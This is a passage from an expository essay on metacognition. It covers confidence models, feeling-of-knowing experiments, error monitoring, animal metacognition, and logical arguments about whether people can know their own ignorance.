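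The model explains both why people feel that they know and why they fail to feel that they don't, whereas the view that missing information leaves nothing to notice explains only the second. It also explains ordinary cases of "I don't know", even when people expected nothing in particular, because a memory search that turns up nothing produces only a weak feeling of knowing. On this model, people with plenty of material, some of it wrong, are at risk of overconfidence. A student who has half-learned three confused accounts of a topic may feel better prepared than one who has learned a single correct account, because each wrong fragment adds to her feeling of knowing and the facts she lacks don't reduce it.

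### Agreement among considerations

*The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (Koriat, 2012) addresses choices between two answers, where having plenty in mind doesn't settle which is right. Someone who wonders whether the capital of Australia is Sydney or Canberra draws a small sample of considerations from memory, including reasons as well as associations and hunches that the person couldn't put into words. Each consideration favours one answer, all count equally, and the person picks the answer that most of them favour. The larger the share that favours it, the more confident the person is. The person judges that share from an impression of how much conflict, effort and time the choice involved, without going back over the considerations.

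Koriat assumes a sample of about seven. (When people listed their reasons before choosing, they gave about three per question, but he thinks that many considerations never reach words.) Suppose that for the Australian question each consideration that comes to mind has a 70% chance of favouring Sydney, which is wrong. Sydney is bigger and more famous, and people have seen more pictures of it. If 1,000 people each draw seven considerations independently, simple probability gives these results:

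| How the seven considerations split | Share that agree with the answer | People who answer "Sydney" | People who answer "Canberra" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 0 | 100% | 82 | 0 |
| 6 to 1 | 86% | 247 | 4 |
| 5 to 2 | 71% | 318 | 25 |
| 4 to 3 | 57% | 227 | 97 |
| Total | | 874 | 126 |
| Average agreement | | 74% | 61% |

About 87% of people get the answer wrong, and on average 74% of their considerations support the answer they give. Among the 13% who are right, the average is 61%, so they should feel less sure. Of the 333 people with at least six considerations on the same side, who should feel the most sure, 329 are wrong.

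If the considerations favoured the right answer 70% of the time, these figures would swap and confidence would be a good guide. Nobody in the example can tell by introspection which situation they are in, because a 6-to-1 split feels the same in both. Thinking for longer would not help either, as long as people kept drawing from the same pool. With five considerations, about 84% of people would answer wrongly, and with nine, about 90%.

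The model therefore implies that on questions most people get wrong, those who get them right should be less confident. Koriat tested this by having 41 people answer 105 general-knowledge questions, many of which he had chosen because they were deceptive. On questions that most people got right, each person's confidence tended to be higher for their correct answers, with an average correlation of 0.47. On questions that most people got wrong, confidence tended to be higher for wrong answers, with an average correlation of −0.24. The same reversal appeared when people matched words from unfamiliar languages with English ones and when they compared the lengths of lines. Other psychologists have found that confidence in conclusions drawn from syllogisms is also related to how popular a conclusion is, and has little to do with whether it is valid.

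The effect is modest. Averaged over the questions, people were 70.9% confident when they gave the majority's answer and 64.6% confident when they gave the minority's. Koriat notes that earlier models could be adapted to make the same predictions, so the results are stronger evidence for the general idea that agreement drives confidence than for the specific idea that people tally seven equal votes. Real considerations are also less independent than the model assumes. Five of a person's seven reasons may come from one newspaper article, in which case their agreement shows very little.

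Koriat uses the model to explain overconfidence. People take their confidence to be about whether an answer is true, but on his account it tracks whether they would give the same answer again. To check this, he compared confidence on 36 of the general-knowledge questions with several standards. It was 12.4 percentage points too high as an estimate of being right, but 12.8 points too low as an estimate of giving the same answer on a second occasion. The first figure doesn't show how overconfident people are in general, because he had deliberately included deceptive questions. His more recent article, *Subjective Confidence as a Monitor of the Replicability of the Response*, maintains that confidence tracks the reliability of a choice and reflects its accuracy only indirectly.

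People can't take into account a consideration they have never come across. If one person knows five points in favour of a plan and two against, and another knows only the five in favour, the second has less information, but all of it agrees. Koriat's two models have opposite implications for the second person's confidence, because having fewer considerations should lower it and having them all agree should raise it. He suggests that people respond to both, as a statistician responds to both the size of a sample and its variability. Whether being unaware of the two objections makes someone more or less sure would then depend on how much weight each cue carries, which the models don't specify.

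### How ease ends a search

People can use how easily an answer comes to judge how well their reasons agree, because a question is quick to answer when everything points the same way. Koriat reviews experiments in which people were more confident in answers that came quickly, and in which making an answer easier to reach raised confidence in it. Ease can even matter more than the number of reasons. In one of these experiments, people who had to list four reasons for their answer had a harder task and were less confident in the answer than people who had to list one.

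Relying on ease is usually sensible, since quick answers are more often right than slow ones. But something can feel easy now and still be hard to remember later. In another experiment that Koriat cites, people studying pairs of words predicted that they would recall about as much whether they expected a test immediately, in a week or in a year. They surely knew that people forget things over a year, but they didn't apply that knowledge. The student revising for her exam may likewise judge that she knows a page well enough because it feels easy tonight, though the exam is next month.

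Ease also affects how long people go on thinking. The psychologist Valerie Thompson uses the term "feeling of rightness" for the sense that a first answer is correct. *Intuition, Reason, and Metacognition* (2011), which she wrote with colleagues, reports experiments in which people gave the first answer that came to mind for a reasoning problem, rated how right it felt, and then took as long as they liked to reconsider. Answers that came quickly tended to feel more right. When an answer felt right, people spent less time reconsidering it and changed it less often. Thompson proposes that the feeling signals whether more thought is worthwhile.

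People use the feeling of having thought enough to decide when to stop, and stopping prevents them from finding anything that would weaken that feeling. In a version of Koriat's model that includes speed, a search can similarly end before the sample is complete. Suppose people facing the Australian question stop if their first three considerations agree. Out of 1,000 people, 343 would stop with three in favour of Sydney and 27 with three in favour of Canberra. So 37% would stop early with no conflict, and 93% of those would be wrong. If the 343 had gone on to seven considerations, they would have found an average of about one that favoured Canberra. Most would still have answered "Sydney", but with a little more doubt.

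A person who then asks "Have I thought about this enough?" may rely on the same feeling that made them stop. If so, the answer will nearly always be "yes", even if they look honestly. Someone who stops a search early may have the contrary fact in memory and never retrieve it, which makes this failure different from the honking driver's.

### When people do know how they chose

Nisbett and Wilson's paper encouraged psychologists to think that people know very little about how they make choices. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested this in five studies with 1,144 people. In three of the studies, each participant made 100 choices between two options that differed in nine attributes. These included size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic for rental homes, and plot and dialogue for films. Participants who chose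 between films had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. After making their choices, participants reported how much weight they had given each attribute.

They also reported whether they added up all the weighted attributes or used a shortcut, such as looking only at the attribute that mattered most to them. The researchers fitted mathematical models to each person's choices to find the weights and method that best explained those choices, then compared these with the person's report. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone adds up all the attributes. Only 40% of these participants did, so the earlier researchers had probably marked many accurate reports as mistakes.

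| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, leaving out people who used only one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| People who reported their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

People knew their weights well. About half of those choosing homes had used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations stayed high when these people were excluded. People were less accurate about their method. More than half got some part of it wrong, although fully correct reports were two to three times as common as the roughly 17% expected from guessing.

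The other two studies used a test close to Nisbett and Wilson's own. Several hundred observers each saw all of one participant's choices and earned a bonus for accurately describing how that person had chosen. The participants received no such bonus, but the weights they reported were still more accurate than the observers', with average correlations of 0.80 against about 0.63 for homes and 0.57 against about 0.32 for films. Participants were also more likely to report the right method. This is a stricter test of self-knowledge than the comparison with the job applicant's file, where the outsiders had only a summary of the details. It also measures each person's own choices, whereas Nisbett and Bellows had to use group averages.

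The results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for the weights. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more. Senior faculty were furthest off, at 0.32. The experts' average prediction for method, 36%, was almost exactly right.

A defender of Nisbett and Wilson could reply that their paper allowed that people know privately what they paid attention to and what they were trying to do. It called this access to the contents of thought, not to its workings. Someone who set out to find the biggest home could report that intention without having observed any process. The conditions also favoured accuracy. The researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and Nisbett and Wilson had said that their own studies didn't cover people warned in this way.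 The attributes were also all plausible reasons for a choice, unlike the position of a pair of stockings.

Still, the claim that people know no more about their choices than an outsider could guess is too strong, at least for choices like these. Carruthers's theory is easier to reconcile with the results, since he holds that people have private evidence in their inner speech and imagery, but he can no longer cite a general failure to do better than outsiders as support. Accuracy also varied widely, from near perfect to worse than chance, and people's ratings of their own self-insight didn't predict it. Someone who feels they understand how they make decisions may therefore be no better at describing the process than someone who doesn't.

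Morris and colleagues didn't test how people judge whether an answer is right, so their results do little to challenge Koriat's models. A person could report exactly which considerations they used and still base their confidence on how well those considerations agreed. The studies also didn't test whether people notice missing information, because the researchers supplied nine attributes and asked how much each had counted. Someone choosing a real home might accurately report that she cared most about size and then about traffic, but she couldn't learn from this that the advertisement had left out the damp in the walls.

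## The view that the mind monitors its own failures

On the third view, the mind registers many of its own failures, so people who go wrong often have some sign of it at the time. A typist who hits a wrong key often knows it before she looks at the screen, and people asked about something far outside their experience say "I don't know" at once.

This claim can be stronger or weaker. If the typist's brain responds differently to wrong keys, that response is a signal, even if it doesn't affect anything she does. The signal is usable if it makes her slow down or delete the letter, and reportable if she can say "I've just made a mistake". A usable signal would have been enough to stop the honking driver, but a passenger who asks "Do you know enough to honk?" can only learn about a reportable one.

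### Predicting what one would recognise

Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, ran the first experiments on whether people can tell what is in their memory when they can't retrieve it. In two experiments, one with 22 people and one with 16, participants tried to answer general-knowledge questions, such as which planet is the largest in the solar system. When they couldn't answer, they predicted whether they would recognise the answer, then tried to pick it from a list. Hart found the predictions fairly accurate, both for answers people went on to recognise and for those they didn't.

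He thought that such a feeling would make an unreliable memory more efficient. Someone who can tell that a fact isn't in memory can stop searching and look it up, or, if it is there, avoid learning it again. Dozens of later experiments used his design. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) write in *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning* that people usually do better than chance at these predictions but are far from perfect.

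In *Feeling of Knowing in Episodic Memory*, Schacter (1983) had 16 students study 72 pairs of words and tested them on half the pairs after about 20 minutes and on the other half a week later. The students saw the first word of each pair, tried to recall the second, predicted whether they would recognise it, and then tried to pick it out from six words with similar meanings.

| | After 20 minutes | After a week |
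|---|---|---|
| Words not recalled, all students together | 268 | 523 |
| Share of these with the prediction "no" | 43% | 58% |
| Recognised after "yes" | 66% | 44% |
| Recognised after "no" | 52% | 32% |

The students' reports about their own memories held some truth but were a weak guide to what they would recognise. At the first test, they recognised half the words they had expected not to recognise, when guessing would have produced about 17%. At the later test, they failed to recognise about 329 words and had predicted about 205 of these failures, or 62%. Saying "no" just as often but at random would have predicted 58%.

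Part of this weakness may come from the test. People can pick the right word by luck or by ruling out the others, whether or not they felt they knew it. Nelson and colleagues tried a test without a list. They flashed the answer on a screen for a few hundredths of a second, then for slightly longer each time, until the person could read it. People needed slightly fewer flashes for answers they had felt they knew, but the correlation was only −0.16, weaker than the 0.29 correlation between the same feeling and recognition. So people had some trace of these answers in memory and some sense of having it.

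When no answer came to mind, people also searched for longer before giving up if they had a stronger feeling of knowing. If the feeling kept them searching, then people can act on it as well as report it. But the same correlation would appear if searching for longer gave them more reason to think they knew.

The view also requires that the feeling come from people's own memories, not from general beliefs about which questions are hard. In *A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance*, Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues (1986) compared each person's feelings of knowing with other people's feelings about the same questions. A person's own feelings better predicted which questions that person would get right, so they passed a version of Nisbett and Wilson's test. However, the general difficulty of the question was a better predictor than either. A student may learn more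 about whether she will remember something from how many classmates forget it than from how well she feels she knows it.

### When a wrong answer comes to mind

Predictions like these work differently when people have given a wrong answer. In Schacter's experiments, students wrote a wrong word for about 10% to 15% of the items they failed. In only 9% to 17% of these cases, they predicted that they wouldn't recognise the right word. These cases were few, but in most of them the students seem not to have realised that they didn't know.

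Hart's procedure tends to hide this kind of failure. Koriat gives the example of someone asked to name the principality between France and Spain. If the person answers "Andorra", the experimenter moves on. If the person answers "Liechtenstein", the experimenter asks how likely they are to recognise the correct name, which reveals that the answer was wrong. The person can then judge whether they know the right answer without noticing the mistake themselves. Schacter avoided this by asking for a prediction about every item. Unlike Hart's participants, the honking driver would have had nobody to reveal that the first judgement was wrong.

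More recent evidence suggests that people have some sense of whether what comes to mind is correct. In *The Relationship between Feelings-of-Knowing and Partial Knowledge for General Knowledge Questions*, Norman, Blakstad and colleagues (2016) asked 26 people how likely they were to recognise an answer before asking what they could remember about it. The feeling of knowing rose with the amount of correct partial knowledge, but didn't rise in the same way with incorrect knowledge. This conflicts with Koriat's finding about wrong letters, perhaps because someone trying to remember a politician's name can reject a fragment that belongs to a footballer, but someone trying to remember a nonsense string can't rule out wrong letters this way. The sample was too small to settle the disagreement.

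### Fast "don't know" answers

A supporter of this view can also point out that people sometimes know quickly that they don't know something. Koriat (1994) explains in *Memory's Knowledge of Its Own Knowledge* that if memory had something like a computer's list of files, it could produce "I don't know" before any search had failed.

Sam Glucksberg and Michael McCloskey tested "don't know" answers in *Decisions About Ignorance* (1981). People memorised facts about various characters and then said whether statements about them were true, false or unknown. They took longer to say "don't know" when they had been explicitly told that the truth was unknown than when they had learned nothing about the statement. If people recognised their ignorance by looking up a stored record of it, being told should have made them faster. Glucksberg and McCloskey concluded that people answer quickly when they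 find nothing relevant, and slowly when they find something and have to check whether it answers the question.

People can also judge whether they know something by its topic. Schacter imagines someone with no interest in baseball who is asked who played second base for the New York Yankees in 1962. They can accurately predict, without searching for the name, that they wouldn't recognise it. Other researchers found that making the words of a question more familiar beforehand strengthened the feeling of knowing, but making the answer more familiar didn't.

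People can report these quick judgments of ignorance, which are usually right because people seldom know the answer to a question when everything about it is unfamiliar. The judgments also prevent a pointless search. But a question in familiar words doesn't produce the same quick sense of ignorance. A student who has heard every term on the syllabus may get no such warning, even if she couldn't explain any of them.

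### Noticing one's own mistakes

In the 1960s, the psychologist Patrick Rabbitt had people press keys as quickly as they could in response to signals, without telling them when they were wrong. They corrected many of their errors anyway, and the corrections came faster than ordinary correct responses. To correct an error, they needed a usable signal that something had gone wrong.

Researchers later recorded a sign of this in the brain. Within about a tenth of a second of pressing a wrong key, people show a small negative voltage over the front and middle of the scalp, called the error-related negativity. It comes too soon for them to have seen the result on a screen.

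People don't necessarily notice an error when this happens. Sander Nieuwenhuis and colleagues (2001) asked people to look away from a spot that appeared to one side. Their eyes often jumped to the spot first, and they often didn't realise it. The early negative voltage was about the same whether or not they noticed the error, while a later positive wave was larger only after errors they noticed. Some other studies have found a weaker early voltage after unnoticed errors, so it may be partly related to awareness.

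All of these errors were slips. The participants knew which key to press or where to look, so their minds could compare what they had done with the correct response. Someone who doesn't know a fact has no correct answer in mind to compare with a wrong one. If the driver had meant to press the brake but hit the horn instead, this kind of monitoring would probably have caught the mistake, but it couldn't have made the driver aware of the woman with the stroller.

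### Wrong answers and doubt

Errors of reasoning are harder to classify, because people often have the knowledge they need and don't use it. In a well-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat alone would cost $1.10.

In *Bats, balls, and substitution sensitivity* (2013), Wim De Neys, Sandrine Rossi and Olivier Houdé compared people's confidence in their answers to the bat-and-ball problem and to an easier version. In the easier version, a magazine and a banana cost $2.90 together and the magazine costs $2, so the intuitive answer, 90 cents, is correct. People who got the bat-and-ball problem wrong were less confident in that answer than in their answer to the easier version. De Neys argues that people detect a conflict between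 their intuition and what they know about arithmetic, even when they go along with the intuition.

People reported this signal only in a limited sense, by giving a lower confidence rating rather than saying "I may have made a mistake". They also didn't use it effectively, since they still gave the wrong answer. They were still fairly confident, and the drop was visible only in comparison with the easier problem. Someone who answers only the bat-and-ball problem and feels fairly sure has no reason to treat that feeling as a warning. Later studies have also found that some people show no drop at all. The drop fits the view that people infer confidence from cues, since an answer that meets some resistance should feel less certain than one that meets none.

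But confidence can affect whether people look for more information. Kobe Desender, Annika Boldt and Nick Yeung showed this in *Subjective Confidence Predicts Information Seeking in Decision Making* (2018). People judged the average colour of a group of shapes and could accept a small penalty to get more information before answering. The researchers designed two versions of the task so that people would be equally accurate on both but less confident on one, and people asked for more information more often on that one.

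This is good evidence for a usable signal, because it separates the effect of confidence from the effect of difficulty. It also shows the danger in relying on that signal, because people sought extra information on the version where they felt less sure, even though they were no more likely to be wrong on it. By the same reasoning, a driver who feels certain won't lean forward to check the crossing, even if little of it is visible.

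### Animals that decline hard trials

If monitoring doesn't depend on words, animals might do it too. The psychologist J. David Smith and colleagues trained monkeys to judge whether a box on a screen was densely or sparsely filled with dots, and gave them a third response that let them skip the trial. The monkeys skipped most often when the density was near the boundary between sparse and dense, where they made the most mistakes. People given a similar task did much the same, and said they skipped when they felt unsure.

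The obvious objection is that the monkeys had learned about boxes and not about their own minds. Boxes of middling density had often led to no reward, so the monkeys could have learned to avoid them as they would a bitter fruit. Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, describes models that reproduce this skipping using only a noisy perception of the stimulus and a history of rewards.

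Robert Hampton's *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember* (2001) reports results that are harder to explain in this way. A monkey saw a picture and then waited. Before seeing the choices in the memory test, it had to decide whether to take the test or decline it. A correct answer earned a peanut and a wrong one earned nothing, while declining earned a less attractive food pellet. On some trials, the monkey had to take the test. The two monkeys were more accurate on tests they had chosen than on tests they had to take. They also declined much more often when Hampton hadn't shown them a picture at all. When they chose, the screen looked the same whether they remembered the picture or had forgotten it.

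Proust reviews several other experiments that separate uncertainty from expected reward:

- Monkeys sorted dense and sparse displays to collect tokens, and one mistake lost them everything they had collected. They could bank their tokens before answering, at the cost of an unpleasant delay, but still had to answer. They often banked them when they were uncertain, so they weren't simply avoiding difficult displays.
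- Chimpanzees had to leave a computer to collect food from a distant dispenser before it was lost. A sound eventually announced that the food had arrived, but waiting for it made collecting the food harder. They adjusted how early they set off according to how likely they were to have been right.
- Rats identified the main smell in a mixture and waited several seconds for a reward, with the option of starting again. How long they waited depended on whether their choice was right, even when the mixture was the same. About 20% of the cells in one frontal area predicted whether they had chosen correctly, and the activity of these cells followed accuracy, not expected reward.

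The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues instead that an uncertain animal is curious or uneasy about the world outside it, such as where the food is, and doesn't monitor its own mind at all. He and a colleague ask whether an animal that feels bad about a hard trial is worried about being wrong or about missing a reward. Proust replies that the rats' brain activity tracked whether they were right, and that Carruthers now accepts that animals value information for its own sake. Some animals will choose to learn early whether food is coming, even if they get less food as a result.

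The experiments are hard to explain if animals respond only to rewards attached to particular stimuli. They show that animals can use a signal of their own uncertainty, but not that the signal can be reported, since animals can't describe it. The animals had also learned from the outcomes of many trials. Proust holds that the mind learns which internal signs predict success by comparing them with past results. People rarely get such regular feedback on everyday decisions, so they may monitor those decisions less accurately than these experiments suggest.

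### Feelings that guide action and judgements about the mind

Proust uses the animal evidence to support a distinction between two kinds of monitoring. One kind, which she calls procedural metacognition, relies on feelings such as ease, familiarity or uncertainty, which lead a creature to continue, stop or try something else. A creature can have these feelings without any concept of knowledge or of a mind. The other kind uses concepts and produces judgements about oneself.

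Young children can have a signal of their own accuracy that they don't express in their deliberate reports. In one study that Proust describes, children of about three and a half learned which objects went with which animals. They then chose an answer and rated their confidence by pointing to one of five faces. Their ratings were no higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but they looked longer at the confident faces when they were right. Infants of 12 and 18 months also showed signs of such a signal by searching longer for a hidden toy when they had correctly pointed to its location.

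Adults may show a similar gap. The psychologist Anthony Marcel had people with normal sight blink, press a key or say "yes" to report that a faint light had come on. *The empirical case against introspection* (Peels, 2016) gives the results for the last trials on which people reported their experience and for the later trials, on which they guessed.

| Way of responding | Reporting an experience: "yes" with light / without | Guessing: "yes" with light / without |
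|---|---|---|
| Blinking | 78% / 30% | 88% / 20% |
| Pressing a key | 68% / 33% | 83% / 20% |
| Speaking | 58% / 40% | 80% / 25% |

People did worst when they spoke about their experience, and much better when they guessed aloud. The guessing came last, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Peels argues that the light was too faint for the results to count against introspection in normal conditions, and that preparing to blink may have helped people see it. Neither explanation discredits introspection, but people evidently had usable information about the light that they left out when they carefully described what they had seen. A driver might likewise give a better answer when asked to guess whether anything is wrong than when asked for a considered report.

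Proust notes that people about to jump generally ask themselves whether they can make the jump, not whether they know enough about the situation. If so, when the passenger asks "Do you know enough to honk?", the driver has to make a judgement that they wouldn't normally have made. They could base it on a feeling of hesitation, if there is one, or on a general belief such as "I'm a careful driver", and the answer "yes" doesn't show which they used.

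In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can accurately report what they are attending to at the time, as when they say their thoughts aloud while doing a sum. Reports become less reliable when people answer later from memory, or when they have to explain their thoughts or summarise many occasions and may fill gaps with inference. People can report little about processes that have become automatic, because these occupy little of their attention. Ericsson and Simon thought that this explained many of the failures that Nisbett and Wilson had collected, since the experimenters in those studies mostly asked people about causes after the event.

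By Ericsson and Simon's account, the student can be trusted when she says, partway through a practice answer, "I can't remember the third cause", because she is reporting a failure as it happens. The account doesn't support her later report that "I've revised enough", since she is then summarising many such moments and predicting how she will do in an exam.

### Whether introspective errors can be detected

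Some philosophers doubt that anyone could establish when introspection is wrong, because nobody else can look into the same mind. If a woman says her mental images are as vivid as photographs, it is hard to see what could prove her mistaken. McKilliam argues in *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science* that researchers can detect such errors by looking for the explanation that best fits reports, behaviour and brain activity together. He compares this with the history of thermometers, which people first trusted because the readings matched their sensations of hot and cold, and later used to correct those sensations.

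McKilliam grants that this comparison needs more support than it usually gets. The same bucket of lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to a hand that has been in cold water, so people can tell without a thermometer that a sensation is wrong. Reports of experience rarely contradict each other so clearly, because two people's experiences may really differ. Peels defends introspection more directly. He examines five experimental arguments against it and concludes that each either tests something other than introspection or fails to show that introspection is unreliable.

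Both of them are mainly concerned with what experiences are like. A report that one knows enough is easier to check, because the person then succeeds or fails. But an outside observer who finds the error afterwards doesn't help the person who is deciding whether to go ahead. In *Introspective Insecurity*, Bayne suggests something that would help, which is that introspection might carry information about how far to trust it. He compares this to seeing something through fog, when people learn about the object and also sense that they shouldn't rely too much on what they see. He accepts that this information could be wrong, but he would give it some weight until there is evidence against it.

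The comparison with fog suits the weak or blurred feelings in Hart's experiments. It is less helpful for the driver, who had a perfectly clear view of the back of a car. That view left out too much, and its clarity would not have revealed this.

### Where the three views disagree

Much of the evidence so far fits more than one view. A person who says "I don't know" may be reading an internal monitor, inferring it from how little comes to mind, or failing to supply something the question named. The views make different predictions on four points.

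| Question | A gap leaves nothing to notice | Confidence is inferred from cues | The mind monitors its failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people know what in particular they don't know? | Only when a question, a routine or their own knowledge tells them what to look for | They can infer that they lack an answer, but can't observe which fact is missing | Often, and sometimes before they have searched for it |
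| Does missing information produce a signal? | No, so people who lack half the facts should feel as sure as people who have them all | Only if it changes the cues, and it may make people more confident | Yes, so they should feel at least slightly less sure or hesitate more |
| Does monitoring fail along with the faculty it monitors? | Yes, because people would need the faculty to notice the loss | Yes if the faculty also supplies the cues, and otherwise no | Not always, so some people should lose an ability and know it |
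| Can asking bring a signal out? | A specific question can, but "Do you know enough?" can't | Only if it leads people to produce new cues, for example by attempting an explanation | Yes, even a general question should make people report doubts they had overlooked |

The second and fourth predictions of the monitoring view are the riskiest. Its supporters could narrow the view to say that the mind monitors slips and failed searches but not ignorance of facts the person has never encountered. That would be reasonable and would fit the experiments on wrong key presses, but the other two views would then have to explain the honking driver.

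On the third point, the cue and monitoring views already differ over ordinary memory. Koriat spent a day trying to remember who wrote a book. He felt sure that he knew the name and that it contained a W and an N. A friend suggested Wason, which fitted the letters but was wrong. He eventually recalled the right name, McKellar, which has neither letter. On the monitoring view, he felt that he knew the name because a separate monitor had detected "McKellar" in his memory, so the feeling was right for a good reason. On Koriat's own cue theory, the feeling came from the letters of "Wason" and was right by luck.

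A set of misleading questions, unlike a single case, can test whether the mind has a separate monitor, because such a monitor should still detect the right answer when wrong ones come to mind. Koriat (1995) found that the feeling of knowing predicted recognition on questions that mostly bring correct answers to mind. On questions that mostly bring wrong ones, the feeling was either unrelated to recognition or stronger when recognition was less likely.

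## Whether anyone can know exactly what they fail to know

The three views disagree about whether people can know exactly what they don't know. Part of the answer doesn't depend on psychology. A person could never know some truths about their own ignorance, however well they introspect, because knowing them would make them false.

### Fitch's argument

Suppose a woman is crossing in front of a stationary car, and the driver behind it doesn't know this. To know "a woman is crossing, and I don't know that she is," the driver would have to know that a woman is crossing. But then the second half of the sentence would be false, and nobody can know something false. So the driver can learn that she is crossing, but can't know that it is a fact they are missing.

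The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch’s Paradox of Knowability* (2002) sets out the proof in symbols. Let p stand for any statement, Kp for "I know that p", and ¬ for "not".

1. Suppose K(p and ¬Kp).
2. Then Kp and K¬Kp, because anyone who knows two things together knows each of them.
3. Then Kp and ¬Kp, because people can know only what is true.

The third line is a contradiction, so the supposition must be false. The proof needs only the two assumptions about knowledge in lines 2 and 3. The philosopher Robert Nozick rejected the assumption in line 2, but others have found versions of the proof that don't need it. A related argument applies to rational belief, which matters because a sincere report requires only belief. The driver couldn't sensibly believe "a woman is crossing, and I don't believe that she is".

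If there is a truth that nobody ever knows, then nobody could ever know that it is both true and unknown. The logician Frederic Fitch published the argument for this in 1963. An anonymous referee had sent him the earliest version in 1945, and in 2005 researchers discovered that the referee was Alonzo Church. Philosophers mostly use the argument against theories in which every truth can be known.

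For a single person, the limit applies only to that person at that moment. A passenger who sees the woman can know that the driver doesn't know about her, and a minute later the driver can know that they hadn't known about her.

### Ignorance of one's own ignorance

The driver could still know "I don't know whether anyone is crossing", which is close to the forbidden sentence. Raleigh, in *What can we know about unanswerable questions?*, separates several kinds of ignorance that are easy to confuse. In the table, p is "someone is crossing".

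| What is true of the driver | In symbols | Can the driver know it? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is crossing, and the driver doesn't know it | p and ¬Kp | No |
| The driver doesn't know whether anyone is crossing | Ip, short for "¬Kp and ¬K¬p" | Yes |
| The driver doesn't know whether anyone is crossing, and doesn't know that they don't know | Ip and ¬KIp | No |
| The driver doesn't know whether they are ignorant about this | IIp | Disputed |

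The third row describes what philosophers call Rumsfeld ignorance, after the defence secretary who spoke of "unknown unknowns". It has the same form as the first row, with Ip in place of p, so Fitch's argument shows that it can't be known either.

The fourth row is second-order ignorance. In 2018 the philosopher Kit Fine proved that nobody can know they are in this state, assuming the KK principle, that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. The proof uses logicians' usual model of knowledge, in which a person knows something if it holds in every situation they can't rule out.

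1. Suppose the driver knows that they are second-order ignorant about p. They are then second-order ignorant in every situation they can't rule out.
2. A second-order ignorant driver doesn't know that they are ignorant about p. So there is some situation they can't rule out in which they aren't ignorant. In that situation, they know that someone is crossing or they know that nobody is.
3. By the KK principle, they also know in that situation that they know it, so they know that they aren't ignorant.
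4. They are therefore not second-order ignorant in that situation, which contradicts the first step.

The driver could reason similarly: "I can't tell whether I know. But if I did know, I would know that I did. So I don't know." The driver has now answered the question they supposedly couldn't answer. In symbols, the KK principle means that IIp implies Ip, so anyone who knew IIp could deduce Ip and would then know Ip. But IIp includes ¬KIp, so knowing IIp would lead to a contradiction.

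Fan (2025), in *Axiomatizing Rumsfeld Ignorance*, calls the result surprising, because it seems that people could in principle know that what they don't know is missing from the list of what they do know. But someone who looked for p on such a list and didn't find it would have only ordinary ignorance, because they would know that they were ignorant about p. They would also need to have thought of p to look for it.

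### Whether people who know something know that they know it

The philosopher Timothy Williamson argues that the KK principle is false. In his best-known example, the short-sighted Mr Magoo looks at a distant tree that is 600 inches tall. Magoo can see that it isn't 1 inch tall, so he knows that. He also knows that his eyes can't distinguish heights an inch apart, and so that if the tree were 2 inches tall, he wouldn't know that it wasn't 1 inch tall. By the KK principle, he knows that he knows it isn't 1 inch tall. He can therefore deduce that it isn't 2 inches tall. He can repeat the reasoning for 3 inches, 4 inches and so on, until he "knows" that the tree isn't 600 inches tall, which is false.

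Williamson blames the KK principle for this result. The argument also assumes that Magoo knows everything he deduces in a chain of 599 steps, so one could blame that assumption instead. *Mr. Magoo's mistake* (2008) objects that the key premise, about what Magoo knows of his own eyesight, is ambiguous and doesn't support the argument once properly stated.

In *Transparency and the KK Principle*, Das and Salow defend a version of the KK principle with a theory of introspection. They suggest that people find out what they think about a proposition by considering the proposition, not themselves. On this theory, someone who wonders whether she knows the capital of Australia thinks about Australia. If she knows that it is Canberra, she is also in a position to know that she knows. But someone who is sure that it is Sydney would use the same method and conclude that she knows too. So even if the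 KK principle is true, ignorant people may have no way to tell that they are ignorant.

Memory gives a more ordinary reason to doubt the KK principle. Schacter's students often recognised words they had predicted they wouldn't. If recognising a word counts as knowing it, many of them knew words without knowing that they did. A person trying to recall a name may also say "I don't know whether I know it", and seem to know that this is true. If the KK principle is false, the third step of Fine's proof fails, so the proof doesn't rule out such knowledge. Raleigh notes that Fine himself showed that, in a weaker logic without the principle, people can know of their second-order ignorance.

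Rumsfeld ignorance is unknowable whether or not the KK principle holds, since Fitch's argument doesn't use it. According to *Fitchean Ignorance and First-order Ignorance* (2023), anyone who is both ignorant and second-order ignorant about something is Rumsfeld ignorant of it, whatever else one assumes. So the person trying to recall the name may know that she can't tell whether she knows it, but if she doesn't in fact know it, she can't also know that she is unknowingly ignorant of it. The honking driver was Rumsfeld ignorant, so Williamson's objection makes little difference to that case.

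In *We Don't Know We Don't Know*, Carrara, Chiffi and colleagues (2019) argue that people can justifiably assert that they have these kinds of ignorance, even though they can't know that they do. In their logic, an assertion is justified when a proof of it exists, and they treat proof and knowledge as separate. This is hard to apply to the driver, who would normally come to know anything they had a proof of.

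### Possibilities that never came to mind

So far, the driver might have had the possibility of a pedestrian in mind, but sometimes a possibility has never occurred to someone. Economists call this "unawareness". In *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) give the example of a person having a house built who doesn't foresee that city rules will forbid the planned driveway. They also distinguish unawareness from failing to understand a term. A doctor fifty years earlier was unaware of the possibility of AIDS, but if someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she didn't know.

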